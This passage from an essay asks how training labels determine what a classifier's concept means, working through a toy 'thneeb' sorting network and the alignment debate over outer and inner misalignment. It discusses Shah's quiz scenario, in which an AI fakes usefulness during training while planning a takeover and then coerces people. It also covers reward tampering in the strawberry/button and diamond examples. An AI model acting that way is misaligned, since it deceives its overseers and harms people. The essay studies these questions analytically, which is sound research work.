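Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training a network to artificial selection. On this analogy, the function of some weights depends on how they helped to reduce the loss. They note an important difference, that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards a lower loss. This doesn't seem to matter much here, because the weights still persist because of what they did. Several philosophers had already applied the idea of function to learning and conditioning, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on how far to extend it.

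Teleosemanticists usually also want to explain how anything comes to mean something in the first place, so they can't rely on functions that depend on somebody's intentions. The warehouse network's training depended on a worker who already knew what a thneeb was, so appealing to it would make their explanation circular. The training can still supply a standard of error for someone who wants only that and is content to take it from people.

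Another objection comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person. This Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, so on the classical theory his states represent nothing, although he behaves just like the original. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce the weights of the warehouse's trained network. The resulting network would accept and reject exactly the same pictures as the original but, on the classical theory, would never make an error.

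Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics, in which functions can also come from learning and design. Shea accepts that Swampman starts without settled content, but thinks he would acquire it as he interacted with the world and learned from his successes and failures. The accidental network is frozen and can't learn, so it would presumably never acquire content, unless its users' decisions to keep or discard it count as feedback.

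### Was the network selected for red or for shape?

Even if training gives networks functions, it may not give them definite ones. Fodor's example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its surroundings are nearly always flies. If the two always coincide, snapping at small, dark, moving things helps the frog as much as snapping at flies. Fodor concluded that we can equally well describe the frog's detector as having either function, so the function can't determine which of the two the detector represents.

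Red and the thneeb shape coincide just as perfectly in the warehouse, so we can't tell from the training record whether training selected for detecting red or for detecting the shape. The record therefore gives us no reason to call accepting a red cube an error.

The standard reply is that selection *for* a property, as with the heart, depends on what the property causes, not just on its coinciding with something useful. But here both colour and shape caused the loss to fall. Redness caused the network's answers, since recolouring the photographs would have changed them. Shape caused the worker's labels, since the worker would have typed something else for a red cube. The loss fell because the answers matched the labels. Similarly, the look of the fly triggers the frog's snap, but the fly's nutrients keep the frog alive.

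Versions of teleosemantics disagree about what a frog represents when it sees prey. Karen Neander argues that a sensory system represents what it was selected for responding to, and that nothing can be selected for a sensitivity it never had. A frog's eye can't detect nutrients, so on her view the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the conditions that explain the past success of the systems that use a representation. The frog's stomach benefits only when the frog swallows food, so on her view the frog represents food. Nicholas Agar includes all the properties that contributed to that success, so that the frog represents small, dark, moving food.

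To apply these theories to the thneebs, suppose the network responds only to colour, and a packing machine has long put the objects the network accepts into moulded boxes. The packing succeeded because the objects had the right shape, and their colour made no difference.

| Theory | What the frog represents | What "thneeb" represents | Accepting a red cube | Rejecting a blue thneeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
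| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Red | Correct | Correct |
| Millikan | Food | The thneeb shape | Error | Error |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Red and thneeb-shaped | Error | Correct |

These are three of the four functions that fit the warehouse labels, so the original ambiguity returns as a disagreement between theories of history's role. Neander's theory seems best suited to describing what the network can detect, and Millikan's to describing what its answers are useful for. Anyone who appeals to history to show that the red-recogniser makes both errors needs something like Millikan's theory. But that theory's conclusion depends on how the packing machine uses the outputs as much as on the training.

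Neander's theory does allow for some errors. If a blue cube under a red lamp makes the network answer "thneeb", the network has misrepresented the cube as red. One could object that the network represents only high numbers in the red part of the pixel grid, and so has made no mistake even here. Fred Dretske raised this problem using ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to water with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Neander replies that a system responds to the nearer cause as a means of responding to the more distant one, not the other way round. The network responds to pixels in order to sort objects, so by her reasoning its answers are about objects.

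Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing accounts fail to remove the indeterminacy, and proposes a new version of teleosemantics based on explanation. Bergman suggests in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that we accept it, much as we accept that the word "bald" has no exact boundary. There might then be no fact about whether the network's "thneeb" stands for red or for the shape. We can tolerate that as a claim about the network, but it won't help designers who know they wanted the blue thneebs.

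In the warehouse, the designers can also remove the indeterminacy by training on blue thneebs and red cubes. Fodor raised a harder case, in which neither of two properties can occur without the other. Every closed flat figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so no photograph could show which of these a network was selected for detecting. One answer is that properties with exactly the same causal powers are the same property. A designer doesn't need to settle the question, because a network that detected either would never misclassify a figure by the standard of the other.

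### Outer and inner misalignment

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers want, have had a similar argument about where a failure lies. They usually discuss systems that learn from scores for good behaviour, called rewards, but labels raise the same problem. A failure is called outer misalignment if the training rewarded the wrong thing, and inner misalignment if it rewarded the right thing but the model generalised wrongly. If the warehouse worker had sorted by colour, the failure would be outer misalignment. If the worker sorted by shape and the network learned to detect red, it looks like inner misalignment.

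The distinction is clearest where a formula determines the reward. Jan Leike, in *What is inner alignment?*, imagines training a system on slot machines that display a list of numbers, o, instead of paying out. The true reward is r = f(o), for some fixed function f. The system sees rewards only in training, so to do well it has to learn an approximation of f. If later machines display unfamiliar kinds of numbers, the approximation may be poor, and the system will then pursue the wrong reward. Leike calls this inner misalignment. The error is indisputable because f has a value for every list of numbers, including those that never came up in training.

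Leike applies the same term to a maze-running agent that learned to collect yellow gems and then preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Leike grants that it is in a way unreasonable to expect the agent to know how it was supposed to generalise, but thinks this is irrelevant because the agent can still competently pursue the wrong goal. Leike proposes retraining the agent on the new cases, using a reward that people trust there.

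Others would call the same failure outer misalignment. John Wentworth, in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, uses evolution as an example. Our ancestors had no birth control pills, so a willingness to take them did not reduce how many children they had. Evolution "trained" people in that environment, which later changed. Wentworth therefore blames the training conditions and classes the failure as outer.

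The general argument starts from the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do:

π* = the policy with the highest expected total reward in training

Suppose a trained policy does something bad after deployment. If that policy equals π*, a bad policy is optimal under the training objective, which is an outer failure. If it scores lower than π*, training failed to find the best policy. On this argument, the red-recogniser is an outer failure, because no classifier could have a lower error rate on the warehouse photographs.

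Evan Hubinger, one of the people who introduced the distinction, replied that the expectation should cover all possible data. That would include blue thneebs, which the red-recogniser gets wrong, so it isn't optimal and the failure is an inner one. Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth's usage would turn practically every failure after deployment into an outer one, since no training environment matches the real world exactly. Wentworth later traced much of the disagreement to definitions, because Hubinger and Ngo were counting errors of generalisation as inner failures whatever caused them. This looks largely like a dispute about words, and everyone involved could agree to add photographs of blue thneebs to the data. But Hubinger's definition also makes a substantive assumption, that there is a correct reward for data nobody collected.

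### Shah's quiz

In 2023 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time researchers in the field. In one scenario, an AI system writes changes to computer code at programmers' request. Throughout training, people correctly judge whether each change is useful and merge it if it is, and the system gets a reward for each merged change. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that add only useless print statements.

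The other scenario is the same, except that the system noticed during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful changes to trick people into trusting it, while already planning to take over the world. Most of the researchers called the scenario without this detail an outer failure, and almost everyone called the one with it an inner failure. Shah pointed out that this makes little sense, since the two scenarios could describe the same events, one in more detail. He considered whether people had thought the hidden plan very unlikely until he mentioned it. One commenter said that this had been roughly their reasoning, but Shah doubted that it explained most of the answers.

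Shah then examined a way of distinguishing outer from inner failures using three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. An outer failure is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and an inner failure is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

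For the thneebs, the ideal objective is to find objects of a certain shape, and the revealed one is to find red objects. The design objective is harder to state. It might be "give the label that the worker would type after a careful look". The worker would then accept a blue thneeb, so the design objective matches the ideal one and the failure is an inner one. Or it might be "give the label that the worker would type at the end of a long shift". A tired worker who has seen thousands of red thneebs might reject the blue one, in which case the design objective differs from the ideal one and the failure is an outer one. The network, the photographs and the labels are the same in both cases. As Shah said, we don't know what rewards people would have given in situations that never arose, and we have to choose a hypothetical situation before the labels "outer" and "inner" apply.

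We could avoid this by looking only at the feedback that people actually gave. The worker labelled every photograph correctly, so the red-recogniser would be an inner failure. But Shah notes that this depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback rewards right answers only when the system reaches them for the right reasons, the labels were bad because they rewarded the network for using colour, and the failure is an outer one. Asking for the main cause doesn't help much either, since the choice of photographs and the network's tendency to use colour both contributed, and changing either could have prevented the failure.

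Shah makes an exception for objectives that a program computes. For example, anyone can work out what the feedback would have been under the rule about dark pixels. The dispute about thneebs therefore depends on the lack of a formal definition of their shape, not on any disagreement about what the network did.

Shah advises using the distinction to organise a plan rather than to sort failures. The plan is to decide what good feedback is, find a way to give it, then look for new situations in which the system behaves badly and fix that behaviour.

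### Would the worker have accepted a blue thneeb?

A commenter on Shah's argument replied that we often do know what feedback people would have given, because we can ask them. This reply works well for the thneebs, since someone can show the worker a photograph of a blue one and write down the answer. It works less well for the farms, where people's answers under duress are what is in dispute, and for a half-melted thneeb. The worker may have had no view about half-melted thneebs until someone asked, and would then be setting the standard rather than reporting it.

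The same commenter had a different objection to the three objectives, that it is silly to classify the network's failures by what the worker would have said about a blue thneeb, since that hypothetical answer had no effect on the network. Shah agreed that this was another reason to distrust the classification. A label nobody gave can't explain why the network uses colour, but a standard doesn't have to influence the things it is used to judge. A student's answer can be wrong according to an answer key that the student never saw. The worker's hypothetical label can therefore make it an error to reject the blue thneeb, even though we can't use it to decide whether to blame the labels or the generalisation.

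A more radical reply is that the feedback never amounted to a function at all. Another commenter described two ways to understand the people who merge code. They might be imperfectly applying a definite scoring rule, the one their judgement follows under normal circumstances. Or there might be no rule beyond the physical process of people reacting to the system and clicking buttons, with some randomness. The commenter leaned towards the second view and concluded that both of Shah's scenarios mainly show a failure to specify the reward.

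On this view, the warehouse labels came from a person whose concentration varied and who had no complete mapping from pictures to labels. That is probably true for pictures of static and half-melted thneebs. It is much less convincing for an ordinary blue thneeb in good light, if the worker would almost always accept it. The worker's judgement can be definite enough for Cotra's example without being definite for every possible picture.

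### Turner on teaching without stating the goal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, rejects a common assumption in this debate, that feedback ought to express what the designers want. Turner argues against relying on robust grading, which means capturing what we want in a loss function so well that a powerful AI system could safely devote itself to optimising it. Turner thinks this is extremely hard, because such a system would search for inputs that fool the grader. Turner also thinks it is unnecessary, because feedback works by changing the weights and doesn't have to express what we want, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

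A dog trainer, for example, may give a dog a treat for lifting its front paws slightly off the ground. The treat is a step towards teaching the dog to stand on its hind legs. As Turner explains in *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities*, the trainer doesn't value slightly raised paws. The warehouse designers could similarly begin with cartoon thneebs in random colours, which no customer will order, if that made the network use shape. They wouldn't need labels for static, or a rule that covers every grid of pixels.

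Turner tests the idea in an imagined conversation with Hubinger, who accepted the dialogue as a fair picture of his view. In it, an AI system learns to run mazes with a gold coin at the end, while a person watches through one-way glass and presses a button to reward it. The rewards also fit the rule "touch a metal disc", and a convincing video on the glass could fool the watcher. Turner argues that neither fact matters if the system ends up seeking gold coins. The imagined Hubinger accepts this in principle but expects that, in practice, the designers would need more reward data to rule out silver coins. Cotra's red-recogniser is an example of what can happen without such data.

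Turner grants that simply rewarding wins is fine in chess, because exact rules define a win. He also doubts that a system has to behave well in every conceivable situation, since probably no human ever has. This resembles the ability view's claim that we should not hold networks to a higher standard than people.

One reviewer of Turner's essay agreed that robust grading is unnatural and that loss functions work like chisels, but thought this made alignment harder. If the feedback doesn't determine what a system ends up pursuing, designers have even less control than they had supposed. Turner is right that people can teach a shape without defining it, as they do with children. The reviewer's worry is also reasonable, because designers who give up on stating the goal in the feedback have to predict what the feedback will produce, which Turner regards as the main unsolved problem. His argument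 removes the standard of error from the loss function, but designers still need one in mind when they judge what the network does with a blue thneeb.

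## The view that simplicity and the structure of the world favour some concepts

"Red" and "thneeb-shaped" both seem like real categories, whereas "thneeb-shaped if at most a metre wide, otherwise a cube" seems contrived. Perhaps the rules that fit the warehouse photographs are not equally good candidates. If the structure of the world favours some concepts, or if learners prefer simple rules, a few examples could be enough to single out a concept that nobody has defined.

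### Lewis on natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the philosopher David Lewis observed that for every set of objects, however random, there is the property of belonging to that set. Very few of these properties make the things that have them alike, and Lewis called those few natural. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

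Lewis used naturalness to help explain what words mean. An interpretation of a word has to fit the way people use it, but when more than one fits, the word refers to the most natural candidate. On this view, "plus" means plus rather than quus. Kripke had objected that simplicity could only help us guess which one a speaker meant, but for Lewis, naturalness is part of what makes it true that the speaker meant plus. A sceptic can ask why naturalness should have this role. Lewis answered, roughly, that without some such constraint almost any interpretation would fit, and our words plainly aren't that indeterminate.

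Lewis's test favours the thneeb shape over the thneeb quape, which has a longer definition. The choice between red and the shape is harder. A tomato, a ruby and a red lamp look red for quite different physical reasons, so a physical definition of red would be long and would probably have to mention human eyes. Kendall defined one notion of shape using only the positions of points. Lewis's test may therefore favour the shape, at least if thneebs are rigid. But the test is about what the worker's word refers to, and a short physical definition of the shape won't by itself make a network classify a blue thneeb as a thneeb.

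### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, conjectures that for most physical systems, a small summary contains everything about the system that matters for predicting things far away. For example, a gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. The hypothesis adds that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that many kinds of learner, including neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth regards it as an empirical claim, and in 2021 thought that researchers still lacked the tools to test it.

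One argument for this view is that people learn words from very few examples. A one-megabyte picture has 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them into dogs and non-dogs is 2 raised to that number. Learning an arbitrary one of these sortings would take about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelled examples, but people usually need between one and five to learn a word. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* concludes that they must do nearly all of the narrowing down before anyone labels anything, by noticing patterns that other people notice too.

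The argument shows that people share a short list of candidate concepts, but they might share it because they have similar brains, not because they get it from the world. Gable, the border collie, lived among much the same objects as people do but extended "dax" by size.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into mathematics. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

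Independence: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Recovery: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Independence means once we know Λ, neither part gives us more information about the other, so Λ contains everything they share. Recovery means we can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ contains only what they share. With more than two parts, Wentworth and Lorell require that we can recover Λ from each part alone. An earlier version, in *Natural Latents: The Math*, requires only that we can recover Λ when any one part is missing.

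If 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias are divided into two batches of 500, the batches are independent given the bias, and either one is enough to estimate it closely. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent of the two batches. Two single flips don't have a natural latent, because a single flip gives too little information about the bias.

Suppose someone photographs an object twice, turning it at random in between. Objects come in two shapes and two colours, and all four combinations are equally common. Either photograph reveals the shape, but shape alone is not a natural latent, because even when we know the shape, we can still predict the colour in the second photograph from the colour in the first. Shape and colour together meet both conditions. In the original warehouse, shape determines colour, so shape alone meets both conditions, and so does colour alone.

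Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information. In the warehouse, an object's shape and colour contain the same information, because we can work out each from the other. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other there, and under it they are in effect a single concept.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem is about translation between two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a model of X₁ and X₂, and the two models give every possible observation the same probability. Each model has a latent variable given which X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

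The two parts are independent given Bob's latent, so it must contain everything they share. If Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, it is something they share, so Bob's latent determines it. For the converse, Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can recover it from X₁ alone. The same reasoning applies to X₂.

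The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, heads or tails, then does the same again. At first, she considers every bias equally likely. Given the second batch alone, her average uncertainty about the first median would be 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

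Most everyday concepts are fuzzier than a median. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) replaces a flawed earlier proof with a computer-checked one that bears on whether a fuzzy concept has an exact definition. It shows that if any latent nearly meets the two conditions, even one that is partly random given the observations, then some exact function of the observations nearly meets them too. The function's total error is at most 1,771 times the latent's. Commenters soon reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it can't be below 1.948. If a fuzzy latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the original factor guarantees an exact one with an error of at most 17.7 bits, and the reduced factor lowers that limit to 0.96 bits.

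The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts and on the probability of everything they might observe in those parts. It also assumes that each of them has a latent that accounts for everything the parts share. A classifier can sort photographs without having such a latent.

Whether shape counts as natural depends heavily on the choice of parts. Wentworth and Lorell's example of something recoverable from every part is the colour of a bicycle in small patches of a picture. A patch from the middle of a thneeb likewise shows that it is red but nothing about its outline, so if the parts are patches, colour has a much better claim to be natural than shape. Shape does better if the parts are moments in time. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes a wooden chair whose geometry anyone can observe at any moment, and whose positions at distant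 moments are roughly independent given that geometry. But the chair also keeps its colour over time.

A commenter on that post raised the related problem that one cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. The reply conceded that requiring every part to reveal the concept is too strict for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that the concept survive the loss of any one part is too lax, because a dog remains recognisable after losing far more than one atom. An intermediate condition, such as recovering the concept from most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms, has so far run into technical problems.

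Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed the research programme and doubted that its theory was a good way to find out whether different learners converge. In his reply, *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, Wentworth admits he was overexcited about one claim, that the information relevant far away would generally fit into a small summary. The mathematics so far shows what would make a concept natural in this sense, but not whether the thneeb shape, or any other everyday shape, qualifies.

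### Simplicity bias

A learner might favour some concepts even if the structure of the world does not. Neural networks have enough adjustable weights to memorise pictures with random labels, yet the same networks do well on new pictures when the labels make sense. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains this by a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, without ruling any out.

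Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty, Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. Suppose γ is 2 and the data are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The curves x, x² and x¹⁵ all pass through both points, but their penalties are 2, 4 and 32,768, so the straight line is the best of the three. If we add a third point at (2, 4), the line no longer fits and x² becomes the best. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one, whatever the amount of data.

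To compare classifiers in the same way, we can measure how long a description each one needs. Let K(h) be the length in bits of the shortest program for a rule h, and give the rule this prior probability:

P(h) = 2^(−K(h))

Each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "accept anything red" takes 10 bits, since a program need only compare the colour values of the pixels. Finding an outline at any position or angle takes more work, so let the thneeb shape take 30 bits and the thneeb quape 45. A standard bound that Wilson uses then limits how often each rule will be wrong on new photographs from the same source. If h makes no mistakes on n training photographs, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

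error(h) ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Rule | Length | Prior probability | Highest error rate under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything red | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 2.2% |
| Accept the thneeb shape | 30 bits | 1 in 1.07 billion | 3.4% |
| Accept the thneeb quape | 45 bits | 1 in 35 trillion | 4.1% |

All three rules fit the warehouse photographs, so the photographs don't change the odds between them. Red remains about a million times as probable as the shape, and the shape remains 32,768 times as probable as the quape. Like Valiant's guarantees, the error bound doesn't help the designers with blue thneebs.

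New kinds of photograph can quickly overturn the preference. Suppose that, under either rule, there is a 1 per cent chance that the worker mistypes a label. A blue thneeb labelled "thneeb" is then 99 times as likely under the shape rule as under the red rule. After three such photographs, the red rule still leads by 1.08 to 1. After four, the shape rule leads by about 92 to 1. The rule "red or thneeb-shaped" fits those four photographs equally well, but it is longer because it contains the shape rule.

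Networks don't calculate description lengths, but Wilson argues that they would behave as if they did because simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights. Suppose a tiny network's weights take up 100 bits. If recognising red fixes 10 of those bits and leaves the other 90 free, then 2⁹⁰ settings recognise red. If recognising the shape fixes 30, only 2⁷⁰ settings do so. Someone who tried random settings until one fitted the photographs would find the red rule about a million times as often as the shape rule. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers trained networks by this kind of guessing and checking and got results competitive with ordinary gradient descent.

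Real training only partly fits this view. A very short program can check whether the number of dark pixels is even, but this rule is hard to learn. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

Description length also depends on the language. In a language with a single word for the thneeb shape and none for colours, the shape could take 10 bits and red 30. Goodman made this point with "grue". Switching between two general-purpose programming languages provably changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but an amount of more than 20 bits would be enough to reverse the result here. For a network, the pixel grid makes red an easy choice. Two-year-olds also receive coloured light, yet they extend "dax" by shape, so what is simple for a network need not be simple for a person.

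Designers can change what is simple for a network. Wilson describes models with a soft preference for treating rotated molecules alike. These models worked about as well as models that were required to treat them alike, and they dropped the preference when the data didn't support it. A soft preference for ignoring colour would similarly favour the shape in the warehouse, but designers would have to choose that preference, as they would a symmetry.

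### Do many different functions pass the same test?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI developers can't control what a superhuman AI would end up wanting. An essay defending the book compared the training data to a teal shape and the trained AI to a black one. It argued that very many black shapes would pass the teal shape's test, and that most of them would look nothing like what the programmers had in mind.

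Zack M. Davis objected that this count ignores how complicated the candidates are. Very many settings of the weights pass the test, but they may compute much the same function, and training tends towards simple functions. Davis cited experiments in which researchers joined the results of separate training runs by a continuous path of good solutions, and others in which models trained on different data developed interchangeable internal representations. Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested that a second training run might produce an AI with different preferences. Davis thought the experiments pointed to a more regular process, although classifiers trained from different random starts still vary.

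The essay's author accepted that there is a bias towards simple functions, but thought it too weak to remove the problem. On this view, we should start by assuming that developers don't know how to choose the right data. Another defender added that the simplest function that fits the data might look weird to us because it follows regularities we haven't noticed. If so, developers would still get something they didn't intend, and the essay's conclusion would stand.

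Davis replied that an argument can be bad even if its conclusion is true. All squares are rectangles, but this doesn't follow from the fact that all squares and all rectangles are quadrilaterals. Davis wasn't claiming that alignment is easy, and allowed that a more sophisticated counting argument might succeed. Such an argument would have to show that the *simplest* function that fits the data is one the developers don't want.

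We can show this for the thneebs. If we just count the four functions that fit the warehouse labels, the designers have a one in four chance of getting the shape. If we weight the functions by description length, their chance is far worse, because one unwanted function is much simpler than the others. But the designers can then predict what will go wrong and fix it with a handful of photographs. Davis seems right about how the failure happens, and this matters for choosing a remedy. The defenders are right that a preference for simplicity is no protection when the simplest rule is the wrong one. Their worry about regularities we haven't noticed is also more serious than the warehouse example suggests, because everyone there can see that the thneebs are red.

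### Patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which Davis brought up in the same exchange, gives strong evidence of such regularities. The researchers picked a random label for each picture in the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset, perhaps "cat" for a dog, and altered the pixels very slightly until a trained network assigned that label. To a person, the picture still showed a dog, so the new label would look wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the new labels.

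The new network classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly. Guessing would have scored 10 per cent, and a network trained on the original pictures and labels scored 95.3 per cent. In a harsher version, the team always replaced each category with the next one on the list, so that what a person could see in the pictures was consistently paired with the wrong label. A network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7 per cent. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with cats in ordinary photographs.

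Later work has qualified this. In a discussion in the journal *Distill* the same year, Gabriel Goh found that some of the success with random labels came from traces of more robust, potentially visible features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the invisible patterns were much less useful to networks that learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. This suggests that many of the patterns are tied to one way of training, which is some evidence against the view that all good learners find the same concepts.

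In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether such patterns are real features of the world that people miss, or artefacts of the way networks process pictures. A lens flare is an artefact because the camera produces the bright disc and nothing in the sky corresponds to it. Someone who understands lenses can still use the flare to work out where the sun was. Artefacts can therefore be predictive too, so a pattern's predictive success doesn't show that it is a real feature of the world.

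Either answer is a problem for the view that simplicity and the world's structure will lead a network to our concepts. If the patterns are artefacts, networks favour some concepts because of how the networks are built. A commenter on Wentworth's project similarly argued that networks seem less likely than human vision to give similar answers to similar inputs. If the patterns are real, the world contains more natural categories than people have words for. Suppose the mould leaves a grain on the surface of every thneeb, too fine for anyone to notice. A network that detected the grain would accept thneebs of every colour and reject red cubes, and the designers would not know that they needed to photograph a thneeb with the grain sanded off.

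## Do labels teach the concept or the habits of the labeller?

Suppose the warehouse designers photograph thneebs and other objects in every colour, so that colour no longer predicts the label. The worker is careful but keeps accepting objects that have the thneeb shape except for a missing corner. On the data-fitting view, the network should learn to accept these objects too, because that fits the labels best. Someone who thinks that training favours natural concepts may expect it to learn the exact shape despite the mistakes. Experiments can help to decide between these predictions.

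### The strawberry and the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article from a wiki about AI alignment, gives a general argument for expecting the labeller's habits. An AI system has the task of getting a strawberry onto a pedestal. To teach it what counts, one person puts various objects on the pedestal in front of the system's camera, and another presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry there. Each press comes at the end of a causal chain:

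strawberry on the pedestal → person sees it → person judges it to be a strawberry → person presses the button

The designers care about the strawberry, but the training data record only button presses. A good model of the button takes the strawberry into account, because strawberries cause presses, but it can also account for later events in the chain, which a model of strawberries can't. For example, if the person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, no fact about strawberries explains the press. Arbital concludes that, for a system that understands the whole chain, the best-fitting concept will always be "whatever makes the button go down".

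We can state part of this exactly. Let H(A | B) be the uncertainty that remains about A once we know B. If the object affects the button only by way of the person's judgement, then:

H(button | judgement) ≤ H(button | object)

Knowing the person's judgement is therefore at least as useful for predicting which button they press as knowing the object. The two are equally useful if the judgement is always correct.

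An image classifier's only input is the picture, so it can learn only those habits of the labeller that depend on what the picture shows. For example, it can't predict the press for the scarf unless the banana peel is in view. With enough data, the best fit is the label that this labeller would most probably give, which is the Bayes-optimal answer for a process that includes the labeller. If that answer is wrong about the shape, alignment researchers would probably call the failure outer misalignment.

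The worst outcomes in the strawberry example also require a system that can act. Such a system might make a plastic strawberry that fools the person, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Arbital adds that this might happen only after a system that had long understood strawberries came to understand people as well. A frozen classifier can't change in this way, so for the warehouse the argument is only about look-alikes.

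### Twenty mistakes in a thousand pictures

Suppose the worker labels 1,000 pictures and wrongly accepts 20 look-alikes. A function that always recognises the shape correctly agrees with 980 of the labels and scores 98 per cent, while a function that copies the worker scores 100 per cent. If the shape function has the same confidence in every answer, its lowest possible average training loss is 0.098, which it reaches by giving each answer a probability of 0.98. The copying function can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes.

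If the 20 mistakes were random slips, a network could still reach 100 per cent by memorising them, but this wouldn't help it predict the next slip. The table shows the expected results on new pictures of the same kind, labelled by the same worker.

| Worker's mistakes | Learned function | Agreement with the worker | Correct about the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same look-alikes | Perfect shape function | 98% | 100% |
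| Always the same look-alikes | Copies the worker | 100% | 98% |
| Random slips | Perfect shape function | 98% | 100% |
| Random slips | Shape plus 20 memorised exceptions | 98% | 100% |

When the mistakes are regular, the usual test on held-back pictures favours the wrong function, because the worker labelled those pictures too.

A learner that prefers simple rules should ignore the labeller's random slips but adopt a regular mistake instead of learning the shape. Over 1,000 pictures, the shape function's loss adds up to 98, or about 141 bits. Listing which 20 of the 1,000 pictures are exceptions takes about 138 bits, so memorising random slips takes about as many bits as it saves. But if the mistakes are regular, a rule such as "ignore a missing corner" might take only 15 bits and would remove all 141. It could even make the total description shorter, since a rough check of the outline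 would accept both thneebs and look-alikes.

### The dispute over diamonds

Alex Turner proposed a training plan in which an AI system first learns a great deal about the world, including what diamonds are. People then reward it for approaching a diamond, perhaps 50 to 1,000 times, hoping it will come to value diamonds. A critic objected that this would work only if the labels were perfect. If some were wrong, the critic argued, the system would learn the labelling process instead, because a model of that process would match the rewards even where the concept of a diamond didn't.

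Another commenter replied that people rarely come to pursue activity in their brains' reward circuits, and that they know about those circuits from neuroscience, not from the rewards themselves. Working out a hidden cause from its effects is hard for any neural learner. A network trained by gradient descent tends to memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding the more complicated rule that explains them. Turner added that the system would already have the concept of a diamond when the rewards began, but would never have encountered the labelling process.

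The critic then defended a weaker claim, that the system only has to pick up simple patterns in the labelling mistakes, not model the whole labelling process. Turner asked what would go wrong if people rewarded the system for 99 per cent of cut gems but only 90 per cent of uncut ones, since it would probably just become slightly more attracted to cut gems. The critic answered that missed rewards are fairly harmless and the danger comes from rewarding a convincing fake. "Things that look like diamonds" may be about as natural a category as diamonds, because people use real and fake ones in much the same jewellery. Turner still expected the many other rewards to outweigh a few for fakes, but became a little more worried.

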